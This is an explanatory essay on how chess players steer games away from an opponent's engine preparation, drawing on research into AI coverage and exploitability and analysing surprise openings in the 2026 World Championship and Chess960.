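# Steering a contest away from what an opponent's AI has analysed

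## What it means for an AI to have covered a position

A contestant who faces an AI, or a person who has prepared with one, can sometimes gain by steering towards situations that the AI has analysed poorly or not at all. Chess players do this routinely. In game 10 of the 2026 World Chess Championship, the titleholder, Gukesh D, played White against Javokhir Sindarov and on move eight chose a move new to master-level chess. Sindarov answered on move nine with a surprise of his own, a quiet rook move to b8 (9...Rb8). The chess server Lichess, in its report *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), called this an "avoid-opponent's-preparation type of move". Gukesh thought for more than twenty minutes over his reply, and the game ended in a draw.

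The preparation that Sindarov wanted to avoid is done with an engine, a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves, usually far better than any human. Players analyse openings with an engine before the game and memorise the moves it recommends. Its evaluations are given in pawns, so +0.5 means roughly that White's advantage is worth half a pawn. To surprise an opponent, a player often has to accept a move that the engine rates slightly below the best one.

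Coverage here means the set of situations for which a contestant's AI gives reliable answers. The answers may come from a prepared file, a trained network's evaluation, or calculation during the contest, and each source has different limits.

### Stored coverage

An opening file is a tree of moves with a prepared reply at every branch, which the player looks up or remembers. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes such knowledge as "compiled search". Other people worked out the replies over decades, and the player receives them ready to use. This knowledge is quick to use and often excellent, but it ends abruptly, because knowing the reply to one move in one position helps the player little in the next position.

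Chassy and Gobet measured how soon players leave known opening theory by comparing 76,562 games from 2008 with the opening tree in a commercial chess program. Masters left it after 18 ply on average (nine moves by each side), and average players after about 14. The researchers treated the point of departure as the limit of what the player knew, which is crude because a player may leave known theory on purpose. The masters were also well below championship level and worked with the engines of 2008, so a title contender's file today no doubt goes deeper.

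Preparation can't go deeper everywhere, because the number of moves to learn grows too quickly. Suppose a master prepares one reply to each of three plausible moves by the opponent, down to 18 ply, for both colours. Chassy and Gobet calculate that this means learning 98,410 moves. On the same assumptions, every further move by each side roughly triples the total. Engines have made analysis easy to produce, but the player still has to remember it, and any file leaves out far more lines than it contains.

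### Learned coverage

A trained network has adjusted its internal numbers on a very large set of examples instead of storing a file of analysed positions, and it will return an answer for any position. Game programs commonly use two kinds of output. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, which indicates roughly which moves are worth examining, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from the position. Many programs train both through self-play, meaning they play against copies of themselves. The policy network learns to imitate the moves the program chose after calculating, and the value network learns to predict which side won.

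Learned coverage is the range of positions close enough to the training data for the network's guesses to be good. Positions outside that range are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and a network that meets them faces distribution shift. The output may give no sign of this, because the network goes on producing probabilities that look just like the earlier ones. A player working from a file of prepared analysis, by contrast, knows when it has ended.

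A network can get worse at choosing moves in positions unlike those it was trained on. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of about 270 million parameters to copy the preferred moves of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, on more than 500 million positions. The network chose its moves without calculating ahead. They then entered it in tournaments against five versions of Stockfish, weakened to different degrees, which did calculate ahead. The network came third of the six in ordinary chess, but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. More than 99 per cent of its moves were still legal, so it could still apply the rules but was worse at picking good moves.

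The loss varied greatly with the kind of unfamiliar position. Mészáros and colleagues had removed from the training data every position that only a promoted pawn can produce, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles of that type the network found Stockfish's first choice 67.7 per cent of the time, only slightly less than the 70.5 per cent it managed on familiar puzzles. On artificial boards with up to fifteen knights the figure was 2 per cent. A contestant therefore can't assume that the network will play badly in a position that looks odd to a human. The network was also a modest player (the weakest Stockfish in the field is rated around 1400, far below master level), so the experiment is better evidence that learned coverage has limits than of where those limits lie in the best programs.

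### Searched coverage

Search, or look-ahead, starts from the position on the board. The program considers its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on until it stops and evaluates the positions it has reached. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option at every turn. A rare move doesn't stop such a program from analysing the game, because it calculates afresh from the new position. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this explains the network's drop in Chess960, since Stockfish plays both games the same way, by explicitly searching for the best move.

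A program's search can stop too soon. If the decisive event is fifteen moves away and the program looks only ten moves ahead, it has to estimate the value of the position where it stops, and that estimate may be wrong. Programs also save time by skipping most branches, and they may skip an important one.

In practice, search and learning are mixed. The Go program KataGo, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail, uses its policy output to decide which moves to explore and its value output to judge the positions it reaches. A gap in what the network learned can therefore affect the search. The program will barely explore a strong reply if the policy gives it almost no probability, and if the value output misjudges a whole class of positions, looking further ahead may only produce more estimates that are wrong in the same way.

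### The prepared person and the running program

A person who has prepared with an AI calls for quite different treatment from an AI that is itself the opponent, though the two are easy to confuse. The rules of chess forbid consulting an engine during play, so the person can use only what they remember of the AI's analysis, and must rely on their own skill once the game leaves the positions it covered. An AI opponent keeps computing for as long as the contest lasts.

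Sindarov's rook move makes sense only against a person playing without an engine, because an engine could have usefully evaluated it in seconds. Gukesh had no engine, and he spent those twenty minutes working out for himself the analysis his file would otherwise have supplied. For the same reason, a human who may consult a program during the contest should count as a running program, at least when there is time to consult it and the human follows its advice.

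Two psychological studies suggest how much a strong player loses in unfamiliar openings. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), chess experts who specialised in different openings recalled positions and solved problems from inside and outside their specialities. Inside their specialities, they performed at about the level of players one standard deviation stronger, and they examined fewer lines in more depth than they did outside them. Chassy and Gobet put a standard deviation at 200 points on the usual rating scale, which they say means that a grandmaster outside her own openings plays like a master. The experts were solving set problems, and a real game continues long after the opening, so the loss over a whole game should be smaller than 200 points.

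Stored knowledge can also harm a player who still trusts it. The experiments in *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. A position that differs from a prepared one in a single important detail may therefore be more dangerous to a well-prepared player than one that is clearly new.

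### When leaving coverage pays

Call the chance that the opponent has not covered the line *p*, the playing strength that the opponent loses there *L*, and the cost of choosing an inferior move *c*. Leaving coverage pays if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

*L* has to be a net figure, since the contestant who springs the surprise may be on unfamiliar ground too. A player who prepared the sideline at home loses little, but one who invents it at the board, as Sindarov seems to have done, loses the use of his own preparation as well. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained shows how the two sides' losses can cancel. On Lichess, playing humans and programs that chose to face it, the network was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. They guess that human opponents rely heavily on memorised openings and statistical patterns, so shuffling the starting position hurt both sides.

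Playing strength is measurable in Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, where a win counts one and a draw one half. For a player who is *d* points stronger than the opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players each expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

In an example with invented numbers, two players are equally rated, and one chooses a sideline that leaves them 20 points worse off than the best move would. The opponent loses 60 points net if they haven't covered the sideline and nothing if they have.

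- If the opponent has not covered the line, the player is effectively 60 − 20 = 40 points stronger, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 0.557.
- If the opponent has covered it, the player is 20 points weaker, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(0.05)), or about 0.471.

The table published by FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives nearly the same values, rounded to .56 and .47. The sideline breaks even when 60*p* = 20, so the player needs roughly a one-in-three chance or better that the opponent is unprepared. Using expected scores instead of rating points gives almost the same threshold, 0.334.

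This calculation is rough because it treats a surprise as weakening one player for the whole game, when much of the damage may come from lost time on the clock, as it did for Gukesh. An engine's evaluation in pawns also doesn't convert to Elo points at a fixed rate. A sideline that the engine rates 0.3 pawns worse may barely hurt the player who chooses it if the refutation is hard for a human to find, but hurt a good deal more if it's obvious.

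Still, the condition shows why a surprise move becomes less effective after it has been played. The move is then public, and every future opponent can analyse it with an engine that evening, so *p* falls while *c* stays the same. The table continues the invented example, and its last row covers an opponent that searches during play.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance the line is uncovered | Opponent's net loss if uncovered | Cost of the move | Expected score |
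|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 0.540 |
| Second use | 0.4 | 60 | 20 | 0.506 |
| Third use | 0.1 | 60 | 20 | 0.480 |
| Against a searching program | 1.0 | 5 | 20 | 0.478 |

Something like this may have happened in the championship match. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 4* (2026) records that in game 4 Gukesh played a very rare fifth move in Petrov's Defence, a bishop move to e2, and that Sindarov took 18 minutes to reply, though neither player ran into major risk. When Sindarov chose the same defence in game 10, about a week later, Gukesh deviated from the earlier game on move three. He may have had other reasons, but Sindarov had had days to study the bishop move with an engine, and Gukesh could not safely assume that he hadn't.

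A player can keep *p* high by varying their moves, but then has more to memorise. Chassy and Gobet estimate that a master who prepared for two options of his own and two of the opponent's at every turn would have to learn roughly a million moves.

A program that can search during play may have no stored answer, so that *p* is 1, but *L* is still close to zero because the program works out an answer on the spot. If the program loses 5 points and the contestant gives up 20 points by playing the sideline, the sideline isn't worth playing, however rare it is. The contestant may lose even more, since an engine is much more likely than a human to find the move that exploits an inferior one. Against such a program, a contestant needs a position that it misjudges even while it calculates.

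### Best responses and exploitability

Game theorists use exploitability to measure how much an opponent could gain by finding the weaknesses in a fixed strategy. It is the score of the best response, the strategy that scores highest against the fixed one, minus the value of the game under perfect play by both sides. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, with a win scored +1 and a loss −1. The best response is always to play paper, which wins 40 rounds in a hundred and loses 30, a gain of 0.1 per round. Perfect play by both sides yields zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

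Always playing paper is a very bad strategy against anyone who notices. This illustrates non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Elo cannot represent such a cycle because it places every player on a single scale, so a rating earned against a broad field can hide a large loss to one specialised opponent. In terms of the condition above, a strategy can have a very large disadvantage *c* against ordinary opponents and still be worth using against the one opponent for whom *L* is larger. Wang and colleagues found a Go strategy that loses to amateurs but wins most of its games against KataGo, even when the program examines ten million positions per move.

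Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, can leave such weaknesses in place. Idealised versions converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training runs stop well short of that ideal, and a copy that shares a blind spot is unlikely to attack it. Developers can calculate exactly how exploitable a program is in some small games, but not in Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. In Go, a successful attack establishes only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack proves very little.

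The attacker also needs an opponent that doesn't change. Wang and colleagues assumed this, and that they could query the opponent's network on any position, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can. Where developers keep the program private, the attacker has to practise on a substitute and hope that the weakness carries over. If the developers retrain the program after each defeat, its *p* starts to fall too.

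## Chess players against opponents prepared with engines

Top chess players spend months studying with much the same engines, and may not consult one during a game. The result depends on how much each player remembers, how soon the game leaves their preparation, and how well each plays afterwards in the time left. In the match between Gukesh and Sindarov, played in Geneva in November and December 2026, each player starts a game with two hours. From move 41 they get another 30 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, as Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains. That leaves an average of three minutes for each of the first 40 moves, so a surprise that takes the opponent twenty minutes to answer uses a sixth of the initial two hours.

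### How a player prepares

A title contender works with seconds, strong players who do much of the analysis. They choose openings that the opponent is likely to allow and run an engine on them for hours at a time. The engine finds the best moves, and the seconds add what it is less good at predicting, such as which replies a human will probably choose and which good replies would be hard to find at the board. They save the results, with notes, in an opening file. The player memorises the most important branches, often 15 to 20 moves deep in the main lines, and rehearses the most likely ones before each game.

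Defector notes that players prepare a huge number of lines to great depth, knowing that opponents will never test most of them. Players also have to understand why each prepared move is recommended, because an opponent can leave the prepared lines at any point with an inferior reply, and a player who has learned only the moves may not know how to exploit it.

### Why the main lines end up level

Every contender can run the same engines. When a team finds an improvement for White in a popular line and wins a game with it, the game becomes public and every other team looks for a good reply. Players either learn that reply, which makes the improvement ineffective, or stop playing the line as Black if no good reply exists. The lines that stay in use are mostly those that engines evaluate as close to equal, and both players know the moves that keep the position balanced.

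The Berlin Defence shows how level a main line can become. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6, where each move is written as a letter for the piece, omitted for pawns, and the square it goes to. White's first three moves make up the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, and Black's knight move to f6 makes it a Berlin. Vladimir Kramnik chose it four times in his 2000 title match against Garry Kasparov and drew all four games. According to Defector, it has been Black's dominant drawing weapon against the Ruy Lopez ever since. Kramnik revived it before engines were clearly stronger than the best humans, so the idea can't be credited to them, but they have made it much easier for everyone else to play the defence accurately.

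The best-known result of this levelling is the 2018 title match, in which Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve games at the slow time control, a first for a world championship. Carlsen then won the play-off 3–0 at a faster time control, which gives players less time to work out positions their preparation didn't cover. Preparation doesn't explain all twelve draws, however. Carlsen missed winning chances in the 115-move first game, and in the last he offered a draw from the better position, apparently content to settle the match in the play-off.

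The 2026 match is another reason for caution, because three of its first eleven games had a winner even though its players have stronger engines than Carlsen and Caruana had. Players who prepare with the same engines can reach a level position after fifteen moves, but they then have to play on without them.

### Ways of leaving the opponent's file

Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, often left well-known theory early with a quiet sideline. In the first game of his 2016 match against Sergey Karjakin, he moved his bishop to g5 on move two, which avoids most of what Black studies against the queen's pawn. White gives up most of the small advantage of moving first in return for a playable position that neither side has analysed far. This suits a player who expects to win a long game from an equal position. Even if both players lose equally useful prepared analysis, the choice favours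 the stronger player and is a poor one for the weaker player, because more of the game then depends on skill at the board.

Caruana has described looking for a move that keeps the position equal but isn't the engine's first choice. An engine may rate four moves within a tenth of a pawn of each other. An opponent with limited time and memory will study the first, perhaps the second, and have only a vague idea of the fourth. In the pay-off condition given earlier, the cost *c* is close to zero, so even a small chance that the opponent is unprepared makes the move worth playing. Opponents know about this method and can use their own engines to find the fourth choice too, but doing so at every turn would give them far too much to memorise.

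A player can also surprise an opponent with a line that few have studied, even though engines rate it slightly worse. Praggnanandhaa and Hikaru Nakamura did this at the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that selects the world champion's challenger. The player is betting that the opponent won't find the best replies without an engine's help. Such a line may work for only one game.

A wide repertoire helps over a whole match because each new opening makes the opponent divide the available study time further. Playing Black in Geneva, Gukesh has used the Berlin, the French Defence (1.e4 e6) and the Modern Defence (1.e4 g6), while Sindarov has used at least Petrov's Defence and a form of the Sicilian (1.e4 c5). *The Masterpiece and the Mistake* (Shahade, 2026) gives an older example. In his 1995 title match against Viswanathan Anand, Kasparov switched from his usual Sicilian, the Najdorf, to another,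 the Dragon, and won. He played the Dragon again two games later and won even faster. A surprise opening can therefore work more than once, though Anand had only the engines of 1995 to help him prepare a reply.

### Why mixing openings pays in a game with no hidden cards

In chess both players see the whole position, so in theory a player with perfect knowledge could always choose a best move and would gain nothing by being unpredictable. Poker players have to vary their play because an opponent could otherwise infer their hidden cards. Chess players do hide what they have studied. During Caruana's 2018 match against Carlsen, the Saint Louis Chess Club published and then withdrew a training-camp video that briefly showed openings on Caruana's computer screen. The video caused a stir because it revealed to Carlsen which openings Caruana had been studying.

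Before each game, one player chooses an opening and the other chooses what to study, and neither sees the other's choice. The table gives invented expected scores for the player choosing the opening. The two scores for the sideline were calculated earlier, for an opponent who has studied it and for one who hasn't.

| | Opponent studies the main line | Opponent studies the sideline |
|---|---|---|
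| Player chooses the main line | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Player chooses the sideline | 0.557 | 0.471 |

If the player always chooses the main line, the opponent studies it and the player can expect 0.500. A player who always chooses the sideline can expect only 0.471. Now let the player choose the sideline with probability *q*. The expected score is

0.500(1 − *q*) + 0.557*q* if the opponent has studied the main line, and

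0.530(1 − *q*) + 0.471*q* if the opponent has studied the sideline.

The player's guaranteed score is highest where these two are equal, at *q* = 0.030/0.116, or about 0.26. The expected score is then about 0.515 whatever the opponent studies. To keep the player from scoring more than that, the opponent has to study the sideline before about 49 per cent of the games, although it appears in only about a quarter of them.

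The gain over always playing the main line is small, about 0.2 points in a 14-game match, but a single game can decide a close match. The model leaves out the work a player must do to learn a second opening, and real opponents divide their time among several lines instead of studying only one. Players also have favourite openings and react to the score, so their choices are not random and an opponent can partly predict them.

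### Surprises prepared at home in the 2026 match

Sindarov led Gukesh 6–5 after eleven of the fourteen games, according to Kommersant's *Синдаров впервые проиграл Гукешу в матче за шахматную корону* (7 December 2026). Sindarov had won games 5 and 6, Gukesh had just won game 11 with Black in 68 moves, and the other eight were draws. Game 12 was due the next day.

The best-documented home preparation came in game 3. Gukesh had played the Berlin in game 1, where the players exchanged queens on move eight and reached a solid position with little risk for either side. In game 3 he chose the Berlin again but put his bishop on e7 on move five (5...Be7), heading for the Rio de Janeiro Variation, which IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) describes as extremely rare. Gukesh played his first 15 moves in about two minutes, while Sindarov had only about eight seconds left when he made his fortieth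 move.

"We checked this move 5...Be7, but not that deep," Sindarov said after the game, according to The Pioneer's *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (2026). He thought that Gukesh had known everything until move 15, and Gukesh credited his team, "who prepared this line". Sindarov said he had thought he was getting a very good position. Preparation can therefore include a move without examining it deeply enough, which may be dangerous because the player enters the line believing that it is safe.

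The surprise did little harm to Gukesh's position, which he called "pretty much equal", with "a little bit of an ugly structure for Black". He also knew some of the plans that went with it. The surprise gave him a large lead on the clock, but Sindarov found accurate moves under pressure and the game was drawn after 60 moves.

In game 6 Sindarov, who had just taken the lead by winning game 5, surprised many people by playing the Hyperaccelerated Dragon (1...c5 and 2...g6). They had expected him to protect his lead with Petrov's Defence, which he had used in game 4. The Hyperaccelerated Dragon had last appeared in a title match almost 70 years before. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) notes that some consider it inferior for Black at the highest level. Gukesh chose one of the sharpest replies, bringing his queen out on move four, and left common theory on move seven with a very rare bishop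 move (7.Bd2). Three moves later Sindarov pushed a pawn (10...f6), and Gukesh thought for almost 24 minutes, a fifth of his two hours.

Shahade judges that Sindarov was "extremely well prepared" and came out of the opening with a great game. Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026) gives him a slight advantage at that stage. On move 13 he gave up a rook for a knight (13...Rxf3), a trade called an exchange sacrifice because a rook is normally worth more. The sacrifice was sound, according to Lichess, although Sindarov had a safer alternative. It did not win by force, and Shahade finds it so impressive because of this uncertainty. It is unclear whether Sindarov had prepared the sacrifice at home, but by move 16 he seems to have been calculating for himself, because he went wrong in a long line and let Gukesh equalise.

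The players could then have repeated moves and drawn, but Sindarov played 19...Na5. Gukesh, who was even shorter of time than his opponent, made a mistake on move 21, blundered on move 23 and resigned two moves later. The surprise had helped use up time that Gukesh badly needed at the end, but it hadn't given Sindarov a lasting advantage on the board, since the position was equal again before Gukesh's first serious error.

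By game 9 Gukesh was two points behind and, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), "took drastic measures", answering 1.e4 with the Modern Defence, which is very rare in title matches. In this opening, Black lets White occupy the centre and hopes to attack it later. Sindarov set up an attack with 4.Be3 and 5.Qd2 and pushed his kingside pawns with 7.h4 and 8.g4, but he hesitated over his early moves and fell well behind on the clock. When he castled on move 13, Gukesh had a slight edge as well as more time.

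Gukesh then spent a lot of time without always finding the best moves. His king move on move 20 gave Sindarov a nearly winning advantage, which Sindarov let slip on move 25. Two moves later Gukesh made a capture that should have lost him the game. Sindarov was about to consolidate, but on move 32 he pushed a pawn to e5, overlooking that Black's queen defended a pawn on g6. The players drew on move 41. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) calls the game the most error-ridden of the match.

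Such a game may still be a reasonable gamble for a player who is behind. Suppose that a solid opening gives a 10 per cent chance of winning, 80 per cent of drawing and 10 per cent of losing, while a risky one gives 22, 50 and 28 per cent. The risky opening has a lower expected score, 0.47 against 0.50, but a player who must win the last game of a match should still choose it because it more than doubles the chance of a win. Gukesh didn't have to win yet, as five games remained after this one, but draws were already of little use to him. The pay-off condition counts only expected score, so it understates the value of surprises for a player who trails.

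The opponent can also respond by choosing a quieter line. In game 7 Gukesh chose the French Defence, and Sindarov replied with the Exchange Variation, in which the players trade a pair of central pawns early and the position usually loses much of its tension. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 7* (2026) presents this as an attempt to play safe. But Gukesh set up his pieces in a rare, combative way, and Sindarov had to defend a difficult position with very little time before securing a draw.

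### Answers found at the board

In game 10, Gukesh played what looks very much like a prepared surprise. The players had entered Petrov's Defence, which both had studied heavily for this match, and Gukesh's new eighth move, queen to e2 (8.Qe2), sidestepped "reams of Petrov theory", according to Lichess. It took Sindarov beyond whatever analysis he had prepared. After thinking for some time, Sindarov found the rook move 9...Rb8, which "definitely was not on Gukesh's radar" and took Gukesh beyond his own preparation one move after his surprise.

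Both players now had to rely on their own judgement, and Gukesh did rather better at first. He spent twenty minutes choosing 10.h4, which made the game much sharper. According to Lichess, Sindarov then drifted and missed several engine-approved ideas that would have made it far easier to equalise. When Sindarov put his bishop on f6 on move 16, Gukesh thought for about twenty minutes more and found a powerful exchange sacrifice (17.Ng5). These two decisions used about a third of his two hours. Sindarov later called the sacrifice a "smart" move and said he hadn't evaluated it correctly.

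Gukesh had his largest advantage of the match on move 25 but missed 25.a4, the pawn move that would have kept it. He later stood slightly worse, and the game ended in a draw on move 43. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) observes that he had come closer than ever to his first win. The line he had prepared at home contributed little to that chance. Sindarov's rook move did what he wanted, but it meant he had to play a dangerous position without preparation of his own.

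Outsiders can't always tell a prepared move from an improvised one. Speed is the best public clue. Fifteen moves in two minutes almost certainly come from memory, while a long think suggests that the player is working the position out, although some players pause to recall prepared analysis and others may pause to hide it. Players' own statements are more direct evidence, but a contender with games still to play has good reason to be vague about what the team has analysed.

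### When the surprise gained little or nothing

Gukesh tried two surprises in game 4. The first was a rare bishop move, which Sindarov took 18 minutes to answer. The second was moving his queen to b1 on move nine (9.Qb1), which nobody had played before. Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026) called it "a beautiful idea", but Sindarov answered it precisely and then put pressure on Gukesh's pawns. Gukesh had to find the right moves to stabilise the position, and the game ended in a draw by repetition. Sindarov hadn't often played Petrov's Defence himself, but he had faced it as White, and he may have understood the resulting positions well enough to manage without having studied the queen move.

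Game 6 contains a failure as well as a success. Gukesh left common theory with the rare 7.Bd2, but Sindarov had chosen the opening and, by Shahade's account, prepared it extremely well. The bishop move may have been playable, but Gukesh still needed his long think three moves later. A rare move isn't necessarily one that the opponent has missed. A team that plans to surprise an opponent with an obscure opening will study the obscure replies too, since it has far fewer well-known games to work through.

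Steering away from an opponent's preparation can backfire. In game 2 of the 2023 World Championship match, Ding Liren, playing White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, pushed a pawn to h3 on move four, a quiet move almost unknown in that position. Nepomniachtchi worked out good replies at the board and won in 29 moves. The pawn move wasn't a blunder, but it did little for White's development, and Ding handled the unfamiliar position worse than Nepomniachtchi did. Ding still went on to win the match.

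Many games are decided by mistakes made after the opening. Gukesh lost game 5 after offering an exchange of queens on move 31. According to Shahade, he had missed a sequence that led to endgames White would win. She regards this as a mistake that players of every level make under pressure, and Gukesh had won the title in 2024 when Ding made a similar one. Better opening preparation wouldn't have helped either player at that point, except perhaps by leaving him more time on the clock.

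### What the clock times and results add up to

The table lists the games of the 2026 match in which an opening surprise clearly shaped play.

| Game | Surprise | Player | What happened on the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5...Be7 | Gukesh | Sindarov had about eight seconds left at move 40 | Draw |
| 4 | 5.Be2 and 9.Qb1 | Gukesh | Sindarov took 18 minutes to answer 5.Be2 | Draw |
| 6 | 2...g6 | Sindarov | Gukesh took almost 24 minutes after 10...f6 | Sindarov won |
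| 7 | Rare set-up in the French | Gukesh | Sindarov became very low on time | Draw |
| 9 | 1...g6 | Gukesh | Gukesh gained time early, then both ran short | Draw |
| 10 | 8.Qe2 | Gukesh | Gukesh took over 20 minutes to answer 9...Rb8 | Draw |

The player who sprang the surprise scored one win and five draws, or 3.5 points out of six. This average of 0.58 is slightly better than even, but it would have been 0.50 if Sindarov had accepted the repetition in game 6. Six games between two players are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none.

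The effect on time looks more consistent. In five of the six games the surprised player spent a long time on an early reply, fell behind on the clock in the opening or ran severely short of time. In game 10 Gukesh appears to have lost the most time, after Sindarov had surprised him in turn. This pattern still needs some caution, because reporters tend to mention long thinks that follow striking moves and leave out those that follow quiet ones.

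The errors are less one-sided. In their summaries of games 6 and 9, the Lichess reports mark seven moves as dubious or worse, four by the surprised player and three by the player who sprang the surprise. Both openings led to sharp positions, which are hard for everyone, and both players were short of time when most of the errors came. Some of the apparent effect of surprise may therefore come from complexity, which a player could also get from a sharp main line.

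A proper test would need thousands of games with recorded clock times. Researchers could find the first move outside known theory in each game, then compare how much time the two players used over the next ten moves and how much each lost by the engine's evaluation. They would have to compare positions of similar difficulty and separate players who left theory on purpose from those who forgot it. They could also record where the engine ranked the surprising move, to test whether Caruana's alternatives that concede nothing do better than lines that concede something. Such measurements are scarce for elite players. The psychological experiments on specialisation are no substitute, because title contenders have teams working to ensure that few openings are wholly unfamiliar to them.

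## Chess960 and Arimaa as changes to the game itself

A surprising move gives a player an advantage over one opponent, usually for a game or two. Players can also agree to change the game so that nobody's opening preparation applies.

Checkers introduced random openings to counter preparation long before engines existed. By the late nineteenth century the leading players knew the popular openings so well that many of their games ended in draws, and around 1900 organisers began choosing the opening moves by lot. Since the 1930s, top-level events have commonly used a three-move ballot. A card drawn at random fixes the first three moves, and the opponents play that opening twice, swapping colours, because some openings favour one side. Balloting forced players to prepare more widely, but the pool contains only about 150 openings, few enough for a dedicated player to study them all.

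Chess has a similar remedy with a much larger pool. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) traces the idea to 1792, when the Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed random starting positions. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, introduced the modern version in 1996 because he thought memorised openings were replacing original play. FIDE added it to the laws of chess in 2008 and has sanctioned world championships since 2019. The game is known as Chess960, Fischer Random or, more recently, freestyle chess.

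### Why there are 960 starting positions

The pawns start on their usual squares, and a random draw arranges the pieces behind them under three rules:

- The two bishops stand on squares of opposite colours.
- The king stands somewhere between the two rooks.
- Black's arrangement mirrors White's.

The king has to start between the rooks so that it can castle on either side. Castling leaves the king and rook on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they began. All the other rules stay the same.

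One bishop can go on any of four light squares and the other on any of four dark squares, which gives 16 combinations. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares. The two knights can occupy the remaining five squares in ten ways, and the last three squares must hold a rook, the king and a rook, in that order. Multiplying 16 by 6 by 10 gives 960 starting positions. The ordinary starting position is number 518 in the standard list.

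Chassy and Gobet estimated that a modest opening file in ordinary chess would contain 98,410 moves. Files of that size for every Chess960 starting position would contain about 94 million moves in total, far more than anyone could memorise. Players can still use their general knowledge of tactics, pawn structures and endgames, and some of the shuffled positions soon resemble ordinary ones.

### How much the starting position matters

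Shuffling the pieces doesn't remove the advantage of moving first. Barthelemy ran Stockfish on all 960 starting positions to depth 30, a nominal look-ahead of thirty half-moves. White's average advantage was 0.33 pawns, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and White stood better in 959 of the positions. Ordinary chess, at 0.28, was slightly below average. White's largest advantage was 0.81, so the luck of the draw can give one player a clear advantage in a single game. Playing each position twice with colours reversed, as checkers players do, removes most of this unfairness.

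Barthelemy also tried to measure how hard the opening moves are to find. His measure starts from the gap between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. A small gap makes the two hard to tell apart. He models the chance that a strong player picks the better one as 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/10)), and defines the difficulty of the choice as

S = log2(1 + e^(−gap/10)).

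The result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. The 10 in the formula represents a tenth of a pawn, the smallest difference a grandmaster can reliably perceive.

| Gap between the two best moves | Chance of picking the better one | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.45 bits |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

Barthelemy had the engine play ten moves for each side from every starting position and added up S over the twenty choices, so the highest possible total is 20 bits. The totals ran from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, with an average of 9.7. Ordinary chess scored 11.2. The position with the highest total is the ordinary one with each bishop and the knight beside it swapped. In some positions White's ten choices total about four bits more than Black's, and in others the reverse, so a short match with only a few randomly drawn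 positions may burden one player more than the other.

There is some evidence that S tracks human effort. In 1,000 online games, players tended to think longer where S was higher, although they played many difficult opening moves quickly, presumably from memory. But S covers only the two best moves and ignores how bad a mistake would be. A position with two equally good moves scores a full bit, even though a player can safely choose either. A position with one good move and many terrible ones scores close to zero, yet it may be more dangerous for an unprepared player. A high total mostly indicates that the players have several good options, which makes a position hard to prepare for but doesn't necessarily put an unprepared player at risk.

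The rankings also depend on how far the engine looks ahead. Barthelemy calculated the difficulty scores at depth 15, because analysing twenty half-moves from all 960 positions at depth 30 would have taken too much computing. In his tests of the starting positions, the average evaluation was stable across depths, but the extremes were not. At depth 10 the engine gave White an advantage of 5.89 pawns in one position, which would normally be decisive. By depth 15 the largest advantage in any position was about 1.16. None of the top three positions at depth 10 stayed there at depth 20 or beyond, and the top position at depth 30 fell from 0.81 to about 0.5 at depth 40. An organiser who wanted to exclude unfair or unusually simple positions should therefore not rely on a single list.

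### Who wins without a file

At freestyle events the organisers draw the starting position only minutes before play. Players can study it in that time, but not with an engine. This restriction matters as much as the shuffle. If a team had the position a week early, it could prepare openings for it much as it does for ordinary chess, and even an hour with an engine would be enough to find and memorise a few good lines.

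The top players in ordinary chess still win at freestyle chess, though not always in the same order. Vincent Keymer of Germany won the first event of the 2025 Freestyle Chess Grand Slam Tour, at Weissenhaus, beating Carlsen in the semi-final and Caruana in the final. Gukesh, who had become world champion in ordinary chess two months earlier, did not win a game there. Carlsen won the next event, in Paris, and Levon Aronian won the one in Las Vegas. Carlsen also won all nine games he played at a large open tournament in Karlsruhe, and in February 2026 he beat Caruana in the final of the freestyle world championship.

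These results fit the view that most of a top player's strength comes from something other than opening preparation. But they are weak evidence for it, because the tour invited mainly elite players and one of them was almost bound to win. Draw rates are also hard to interpret, because several of the events used faster time controls and knockout matches, which tend to produce more decisive games in any form of chess.

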